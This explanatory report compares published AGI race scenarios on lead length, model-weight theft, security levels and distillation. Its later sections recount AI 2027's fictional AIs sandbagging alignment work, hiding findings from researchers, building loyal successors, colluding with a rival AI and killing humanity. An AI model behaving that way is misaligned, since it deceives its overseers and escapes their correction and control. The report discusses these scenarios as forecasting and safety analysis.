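# Lead duration and weight theft in published AGI race scenarios

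## What is a lead in AI, and what could a rival steal?

Since 2024, several widely read documents have described a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most work. An American company usually leads a Chinese one, and much of what happens next depends on how many months separate them and whether the Chinese side steals what the American side has built. Three of these documents, written about a year apart, are quite different kinds of writing.

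In *Situational Awareness*, a long advocacy essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American AI companies guard their work about as well as an ordinary start-up does. He wants the US government to step in and calls better security perhaps "the single most important thing we need to do today".

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is a prize-winning forecaster. The team says its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. They wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

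The newest of the three is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released on 14 May 2026. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its limits on chip sales to China and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models, and the democracies are well ahead; Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible. In the second, Washington has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead. Anthropic competes with the labs whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so its numbers deserve checking.

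### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives a probability or a range of dates for a defined event, while a scenario follows one path through many events and shows how each leads to the next. Adding uncertain events makes the whole path less likely. If a scenario needs ten events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, it has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

*AI 2027* is a scenario with forecasts in separate supplements. In one of them, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give a median of about one year, with wide error margins, between the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers and artificial superintelligence. For this estimate, they assume that the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training stops growing.

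The dates need the same care. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance and every later year less, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2028. So if no theft happens in February 2027, that will be weak evidence against the broader claim that a state will steal a frontier model at some point. Anthropic's two scenarios instead describe the results it expects from two policy choices, and it wrote them to recommend one of the two.

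### Calendar time and human-pace progress

A lead is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If a Chinese company will need six months to match the model an American company has today, the American lead, or the Chinese lag, is six months. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026, while OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. Nobody can observe today's lead because it depends on when the follower catches up. Analysts can only look at how long followers took to match earlier models and assume the present gap is similar.

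Calendar time is a good measure of how far one company is ahead of another as long as research moves at a steady speed, but a poor one if AI systems start doing the research. For that case, Kokotajlo and his co-authors use the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithmic research goes with its AI systems than without them. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. Multiplying calendar time by the multiplier gives human-pace progress, the time human researchers without AI would have needed for the same advance.

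If a leader is two months ahead and its multiplier has been 25 for those two months, the distance between the companies is 2 × 25 = 50 months of human-pace progress. A follower that also has a multiplier of 25 covers that distance in two months. A follower without AI help needs the full 50 months, in which case the lead in the strict sense was 50 months all along. Stealing the leader's AI can therefore help a rival in two ways, by shortening the distance and by speeding up the rival's own research.

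The multiplier covers only algorithms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors split AI progress into two parts of roughly equal weight: compute, the computing power available to train and run models, and better algorithms, the methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Limiting the multiplier to algorithms makes sense because AI agents can write training code and propose experiments immediately, while new compute arrives only as fast as chip factories, power supplies and budgets allow. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 25 speeds up AI progress as a whole by a factor of only about 13 (half of 25 plus half of 1). In the example above, the leader gained 50 months of algorithmic progress and two months of growth in compute.

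*AI 2027* makes two more clarifications that affect what a lead is worth. First, the multiplier accounts for everything that slows research down, including waiting for experiments to finish. That is why, in the story, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each running at 30 times human speed, raises OpenBrain's multiplier only to 4. Second, the multiplier is relative to the human pace of research. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year and the multiplier then jumped to 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before researchers ran out of improvements to find. A month of human-pace progress is therefore a measure of research time, and a late month may yield much less than an early one.

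### Weights, secrets and outputs

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own chips. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, wrote the standard report on protecting weights. It chose them because they hold in one place what a whole project paid to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and, according to RAND, still needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough compute to run the model.

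The compute a thief needs depends on the use. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. That is cheap for a criminal group that wants answers from a model with its safeguards removed. A state that wants the model to do AI research would pay much more, because it must run thousands of copies day and night. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has the stolen weights of Agent-2 but still scrambles to run the model efficiently, in a country that had about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. The theft doesn't change that share. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2 every day, while the thief has only the version from the morning of the theft.

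Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same compute. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call them insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, and include everything from model architectures to cheap adjustments made after training. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

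Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*, compares stealing 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. He puts the difference in size at a factor of about a million, though his figures give about two billion. A company can monitor its data centres for terabytes being moved, but it has no such defence against an employee memorising a kilobyte. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to its secrets. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get at something important.

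Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief a working capability at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained a full year of such progress, and could not have found any of it alone, would need only about a third of the compute for the same result. This is an upper bound on the saving, because researchers elsewhere rediscover many ideas, some within weeks. The rival also needs the chips, data and engineers to use the methods. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

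A rival can also collect a model's outputs and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it copies part of the original model's ability without any access to its weights. AI companies distil their own models to make small, cheap ones out of large, expensive ones. Anthropic calls distilling a competitor's model without permission a distillation attack, and RAND had already included distillation in its list of attack methods in 2024. The rival doesn't have to break into a secure server, because the company sends the outputs to its customers anyway. The company can defend itself by limiting how much each account can request and looking for suspicious patterns in the requests.

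A rival can distil only the models that customers can query, which explains part of the difference between the documents. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so DeepCent cannot distil it and would have to steal it. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier through their talent, loopholes in American export controls and distillation, and does not include stolen weights in that explanation.

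### RAND's security levels

How hard a model is to steal depends on the defender and on how badly the attacker wants it. RAND's 2024 report, which *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both draw on, defines a five-step scale for each side. Each security level (SL) describes a system that should stop attackers of a given strength.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
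| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, state infrastructure |
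| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. So whether SL4 would hold against China depends on whether Beijing treats an American model as one target among many or as a national priority. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but describes SL5 more cautiously, as a level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In mid-2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

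These levels are expert judgements drawn from interviews with about 30 specialists, who agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a company "has SL3" is therefore better evidence of which precautions it has taken than of its odds against a foreign intelligence service.

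RAND designed the scale for weights. Dean extends it to secrets with a separate set of levels, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because a company can protect one well and the other poorly. The RAND team gives the example of a company at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Dean also sets a stricter test. A company reaches a level for weights only if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of that strength who tries to take them within two months. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research. He expects the test for secrets to be much harder to pass.

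## What does Situational Awareness assume about theft and the lead?

Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to protect algorithmic secrets first, even though they are hard to protect, because he thought they would matter sooner than weights. In June 2024, he believed China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe behind them. He expected weights to become worth a huge operation to steal once a model could do the work of an AI researcher, perhaps around 2027.

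Situational Awareness argues that labs' algorithmic secrets were already worth stealing because labs were running out of internet text to train on, a problem it calls the data wall. It expects researchers to get past the data wall with new methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), self-play and training data written by AI systems. Because labs were already working on these methods, it concludes that they needed to protect their secrets from foreign states years before they needed to protect their weights.

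*Situational Awareness* calls for work on weight security to begin at once, because secure data centres take years to build. The theft it warns about most is of weights at the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research and progress speeds up sharply. If China stole an automated researcher at that point, according to the essay, it could run its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. *AI 2027* describes a similar theft and gives a date for it.

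### Are secrets worth a cluster 100 times larger?

Aschenbrenner claims that within a few years algorithmic secrets will matter more than a training cluster (the linked chips that train one model) 10 or 100 times larger. The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* gives the numbers behind this claim. Between 2012 and 2021, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result in image recognition to about a third each year. The research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner extends the trend and expects algorithms to become 10 to 1,000 times more efficient between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of 100.

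If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage is about four. So for the secrets to be worth a cluster 100 times larger, they would have to include all the algorithmic progress that *Situational Awareness* expected between GPT-4 and 2027, and Chinese labs would have to make none of it themselves. If Chinese labs were only six months behind in algorithms, the secrets would be worth less than a doubling of compute. The hundredfold claim depends on the assumption that American labs will be years ahead unless their secrets leak.

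Situational Awareness makes a second argument that doesn't depend on the trend. If the data wall is real, a lab without a way past it can't fix the problem by buying more chips, and one stolen idea could be worth more than any cluster. But it acknowledges that the data wall makes forecasts uncertain in both directions, and that progress might stall.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that a stolen recipe might be useless to a company that lacks the know-how to follow it. He thinks Chinese labs already have the engineering skill for large training runs, and that the rest, such as a model's architecture, could be explained in a one-hour call. He expects China to make adequate chips, at two to three times the American cost for the same performance, and to build power stations faster than the United States. On this view,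 algorithms are the main thing China lacks. But engineers who are good enough to use a stolen recipe straight away might also be good enough to work it out themselves.

### What each length of lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner never gives a single estimate of the American lead. He gives several lengths and attaches consequences to each.

| Lead | What he expects it to mean |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 months | Both sides race through the intelligence explosion with no room for safety work |
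| "Mere months" | Possibly a decisive military advantage, if the explosion is fast |
| 1 to 2 years | A reasonable margin for safety and for the unstable period that follows |
| 2 years, his "healthy lead" | Time to deal with each new danger and to slow down where necessary |
| 1 to 3 years | A military advantage like the one the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991 |

The healthy lead is a buffer because the leader can use part of it to slow down. Aschenbrenner talks of "cashing in" part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that the systems are safe, or by moving a large share of compute to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend). After a six-month pause, a leader that had been two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, while one that had been two months ahead would be four months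 behind. Aschenbrenner would also use the time to have AI systems develop defences against new weapons, and to let officials make decisions at a human pace.

Situational Awareness proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. This assumes that both governments can tell how far ahead the leader is, which is hard when nobody can observe today's lead. A leader that believes a few months could decide a war, and isn't sure whether it is 6 or 24 months ahead, may refuse to give up any of its lead.

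The military claims depend on very fast progress. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military technology developed in less than a decade, so each calendar year would bring more than ten years of ordinary progress. He estimates that the coalition in the Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, so the comparison fits a lead of two or three years better than a lead of one. He thinks a lead of a couple of years might even let the leader destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used.

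A lead of a few months would be decisive for a different reason. It could separate AI at about human level from AI far above it, and the more advanced AI might disable older militaries by hacking before the leader had built any new weapons. Aschenbrenner (2024) assumes here that automated researchers would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. That pace corresponds to a progress multiplier of 10 in *AI 2027*, and it would make a two-month lead equal to 20 months of progress at the human pace.

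### Which claims have evidence behind them

The trend in algorithmic progress has the best support, since it comes from published measurements. The assumption of weak security also has some support. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated its own weight security at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, and he thinks stopping North Korea would take level 3. American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying AI files by pasting them into Apple Notes and saving them as PDFs, and nobody noticed at the time.

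Other support is hearsay. Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone on Google's Gemini paper with job offers. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme to protect them. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that China downloads all American AI research every night, but Andreessen calls this his "own assumption".

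Aschenbrenner also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor and, after pressure from his colleague Leo Szilard, kept the result secret. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published figure to check against, and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. The case shows that one secret can matter a great deal, but also that its value depends on the rival, because a correct German measurement would have made Fermi's secrecy useless.

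Several of the claims that matter most to the argument have no evidence behind them:

- Aschenbrenner doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months in which he expects the key breakthroughs to leak.
- He gives no reason why two years would be enough for safety work, or why the extra alignment research would take six months rather than three years.
- He supports the default lead of "years" mainly by observing that American labs had made the recent breakthroughs. His one example of a measured gap is Yi-Large, a Chinese model that reached roughly GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4.

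### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. In some passages he says the leak will happen, but in another he says it "may well" happen unless security improves. The conditional version is much harder to prove wrong because labs did tighten their security after 2024.

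A court case tracing an unpublished method from an American lab to a Chinese one would confirm the forecast, as would a company's admission or a statement by an intelligence agency. None has become public, but that is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Passing on a secret in conversation leaves no record. A Chinese lab that found the same idea independently would look just like one that stole it, and outsiders can't compare the two methods if the American one was never published.

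The only published scorecard for this forecast is the AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website that uses AI to help with its assessments. Its entry, current to April 2026, reports no public evidence that anyone had taken a complete set of frontier weights to China. That doesn't test the forecast, because Aschenbrenner expected the secrets to be stolen first. The entry also lists Ding's conviction, but he took the files in 2022 and 2023, before the essay came out, so his case can't confirm its forecast.

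The closest match is an accusation that American agencies published in September 2026. They said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had distilled American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, 2026). China denies it. The dates fit, because the agencies trace the activity back to at least late 2024 (RTTNews, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities*, 2026). Some of the prompts were meant to extract the models' hidden reasoning.

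CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. Even if they are right, the companies copied the models' outputs. Hidden reasoning can teach another model to solve similar problems, but it doesn't show how the American lab trained the original. Distillation also differs from the spies, bribes and careless talk that Aschenbrenner warned about.

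Reasoning models, a breakthrough of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind, also reached China without any known theft. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known one, a few months after the essay, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was about as capable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long assessment of his forecasts, attributes DeepSeek's success to published papers and reverse engineering on a much smaller budget. Someone may also have passed on a useful hint, but there is no public evidence of this.

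### How the scorecards grade him

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that by May 2026 Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy had mostly come true or were on course, while most of his political ones had not. On espionage, it credits him with predicting that AI know-how would spread, but faults him for naming the wrong channel. But it also says he predicted that China would catch up by stealing weights, when he had called stolen secrets the more likely route.

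In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the owner of a website that tracks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* graded eight of them, with substantial help from the AI model Claude. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. None of the eight concerned espionage. The forecast graded wrong was that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and the grader would reconsider the grade only if the gap passed 18 months for two generations in a row. On this view, locking down the labs "buys time, not denial".

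Aschenbrenner wanted time, though, and a gap of a few months is less damaging to his forecast than the grade suggests. He expected a lead of years only if the labs kept their secrets. If they didn't, he expected China to match them. He would therefore predict a small gap after a leak, but one would also expect a small gap if Chinese labs were good at research.

The two explanations differ on whether Chinese labs produce their own innovations, and the evidence on that point goes against Situational Awareness. According to the same scorecard, Epoch AI regards two of DeepSeek's changes to model design as real innovations. If they are, better security would have given the United States less time than Situational Awareness assumed.

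### Does the essay encourage the race it describes?

Some critics worry more about what governments would do if they believed Aschenbrenner than about whether he is right. Kannegieter (2024) writes in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who think a contest for survival will be over in a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He compares this with the domino theory, the Cold War fear that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. He also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecasts.

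Kannegieter's case rests partly on AGI being much further off than 2027, and progress has since been faster than he expected. But his objection also applies if timelines are short, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race, whether or not the rival is. In 2024, Aschenbrenner was reassured by his belief that Beijing hadn't yet grasped what AGI would mean, but he then published a 165-page explanation of it.

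Situational Awareness argues that restraint would not hold. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, either side could win outright with a secret crash programme, and both know it. Situational Awareness therefore sees only one safe route, which is for one side to get well ahead and then offer terms.

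Situational Awareness's argument against a treaty depends on its claim that a lead of months is decisive. If turning better AI into military power takes years, a country gains less by cheating and the other side has longer to notice and respond, so a treaty looks more realistic.

Aschenbrenner's advice on security is easier to defend. Locking down a lab extends its lead without making anyone go faster, and he accepts that it would slow American research, perhaps by 10%. Someone who fears a race could support this advice and reject the rest of Situational Awareness, including the trillion-dollar clusters and the government-run AGI project.

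So far, Washington has not followed Aschenbrenner's plan. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the government did not take over the labs, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a 25% levy. Rozen and Vicens report that by September 2026 the US and Chinese governments were preparing to talk about AI safety risks.

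## What happens before and after the theft in AI 2027?

Aschenbrenner's worst case was that China would steal an automated researcher just as AI research sped up. *AI 2027* describes something close to that. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Before the theft, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. By August it is two months behind, and American officials spend the autumn arguing about whether that lead is long enough for them to slow down. The story then splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending.

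The table below shows how the lead changes through both endings. The multipliers for December 2026, April 2027 and December 2027 come from Dean, and everything else comes from the story. A dash means there is no figure for that date.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world AI compute | DeepCent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | 1.5 | – | – | About 6% (half of China's 12%) |
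| December 2026 | About 6 months | 2 | 1.5 | – | – |
| February 2027 (theft) | – | 3 | – | Twice DeepCent's | – |
| April 2027 | – | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| October 2027 (vote) | 2 months | 70 | – | 20% | – |
| **Race ending** | | | | | |
| November 2027 | 3 months | – | – | – | – |
| December 2027 | – | 1,000 | 200 | – | – |
| **Slowdown ending** | | | | | |
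| November 2027 | Shrinking | 20 | – | 50% | – |
| December 2027 | None | – | – | Five times DeepCent's | – |
| February 2028 | "Close behind" | 200 | 150 | – | – |

These numbers are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based the story through 2026 largely on existing trends, but they think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they describe.

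### Beijing's choice in 2026

In early 2026, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 to make its algorithmic research 50% faster. Its executives realise that a theft would now do more damage. A year earlier, the worst a spy could do was leak algorithmic secrets, but a rival with Agent-1's weights could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. OpenBrain's defences would currently stop only opportunistic hackers (SL2).

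AI 2027 draws on the release of DeepSeek's R1, a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, to estimate that DeepCent lags by six months in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the true gap was longer than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 internally for a few months before the launch. That supports a lag of several months, though it is only one case.

China gets its 12% of the world's AI compute by smuggling chips, buying older ones legally and making its own, which are about three years behind the leading chips. The General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, now commits to a national AI effort. China's AI companies start sharing their research, and almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a group led by DeepCent. Most new chips go to a single guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. Some Party members discuss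 blockading or invading Taiwan.

Before the theft in AI 2027, Chinese spies routinely pass OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets to Beijing. The weights are much harder to steal, and OpenBrain protects them at security level 3 (SL3). China's hackers think they can steal them with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Beijing can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will by then be too strong to breach.

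China waits to steal Agent-2 instead of taking Agent-1, and Dean's figures suggest why that is sensible. He puts DeepCent's own multiplier at 1.5 by December 2026, the same as Agent-1 gave OpenBrain at the start of the year. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 would therefore have given China a speedup it was going to reach within months anyway. Agent-2 is worth more because it triples OpenBrain's speed, while DeepCent's own models give a multiplier of only 1.5. Waiting works because OpenBrain's security improves more slowly than its models do.

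### The theft and the American response

In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human engineers at designing and running AI experiments. It is as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain keeps it in-house because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and because the company would rather use it for research than sell it. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know everything it can do. Several of them are spies, often because China has threatened their families.

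OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense in February. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President sides with advisers from the tech industry and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Before the requirements can make a difference, the Chinese leadership orders the theft. The attackers get in through the legitimate access of an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. The theft takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs point strongly to a state operation. Russia tries to steal the model at the same time but has prepared too late.

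The February theft was probably China's only chance to steal the weights. OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections soon afterwards, but keeps the links between the data centres that train its models, because cutting those would slow research too much. By May, repeating the February operation would take more than three months, and American intelligence agencies expect to notice if China prepares a bigger one. In Dean's account, OpenBrain reaches SL5 for its weights in December 2027, with government help.

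Secrets are harder to protect. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some employees who sympathise with AI safety, the last group for fear that they might talk to the press. The theft therefore leads to the removal of some of the people most likely to argue for caution later in the year. One spy remains at the company and keeps sending secrets to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff and catches the spy.

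The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then, China has 40% of its AI compute at the Tianwan site, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious damage at first. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. According to Dean, sabotage gets more effective as the hacking AIs improve. He estimates that American attacks slow DeepCent's research by 3% in April, 10% in August and 40% in December, while China never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%.

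### How six months becomes two

DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running well. The company has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, spread over a larger number of weaker chips from different makers, which are hard to link together. Most of the fixes take effort and testing, work that Agent-2 itself does well. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. In April, Dean gives DeepCent a multiplier of 4 against OpenBrain's 5, the closest the two get before the vote.

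OpenBrain then widens its lead. By March it has built Agent-3, which programs better than the best humans. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent keeps training the stolen Agent-2 and reaches 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain. AI 2027 describes DeepCent as moving at half OpenBrain's pace by then, mainly because it lacks compute, although 10 is two-fifths of 25.

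In August, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. China's share was 12% a year earlier, but DeepCent now uses almost all of it instead of half. This concentration is China's only advantage in compute. DeepCent also no longer trails most of the American industry. In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. If their unreleased models are no better, the theft has put DeepCent ahead of every American company except OpenBrain.

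The stolen weights explain only part of this, because Beijing also learns how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for its successor, Agent-4, before the last spy is caught. After August, DeepCent no longer has the spy or a realistic chance of stealing another model, and Washington has tightened its chip restrictions again, so China expects the gap to grow.

Officials in Washington wonder whether a six-month lead in AI hacking could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, and the Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the doves want to try another theft, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan, which supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also asks about an arms control treaty,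 but American diplomats aren't interested.

### "Just two months behind"

In September, OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, and its multiplier reaches 50. Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work.

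The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a system that is easier to understand, even if it is weaker. OpenBrain's leaders take the idea seriously, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". They fear that a unilateral pause could give China the lead and "control over the future". In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to run OpenBrain jointly. The safety researchers make their case again, and their opponents reply that DeepCent is "still just two months behind".

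For that reply to settle the question, a pause also has to cost about two months or more, and losing the lead has to be worse than trusting an AI that may be hostile. Nobody in *AI 2027* says how long the pause would last. The two-month figure is also less certain than the committee's debate suggests. In the scenario, China catches America's last spy inside DeepCent in May, so by October Washington must be judging the gap from other kinds of intelligence.

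The case against a pause also depends on there being no other way to keep the lead. Opponents of a pause mention two, sabotage and a last-minute treaty, and dismiss both as extreme and unlikely. They don't mention the plan the White House drew up in August to give OpenBrain its American rivals' compute. In the slowdown ending, the government carries out that plan within weeks, and it keeps the United States in the race.

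The chief executive claims to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research goes on at nearly full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 against, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend either path as a whole.

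### The race ending

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its rules, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow OpenBrain's rules, and the company puts Agent-5 to work in November.

DeepCent is now three months behind, so refusing to slow down has gained the United States a month. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom, partly because China is only a few months behind. The General Secretary is afraid that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. The United States refused to pause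 in October because its lead was too short, and it refuses in November because it doesn't want to give that lead up. Leaders who reason like this would never use any of Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" to slow down, however long it was.

By December, Dean puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 1,000 and DeepCent's at 200. Without American sabotage, DeepCent's would be about 330. By then Agent-5 is advising members of Congress and military commanders, and AI 2027 says December was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future.

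In early 2028, DeepCent has its own superhuman model, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned (it pursues goals its makers didn't intend). It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each country's AI tells its government that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both governments let the AIs run special industrial zones. By the end of the year, these zones are producing a million robots a month.

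The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty that the AIs propose. The two countries replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations but actually serves a bargain between the two old AIs. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. The American lead makes no difference to who survives. China's AI was behind, but it was strong enough that Agent-5 preferred a deal to a fight.

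### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise fivefold. The researchers question isolated copies of the model about its past research, and the copies contradict one another. They learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal reasoning, but hid this so that it could build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

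The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so researchers would see any plot in its reasoning. It is also slower, with a multiplier of barely 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. OpenBrain spends October training a model that is worse than the one it had in September, while DeepCent continues at full speed.

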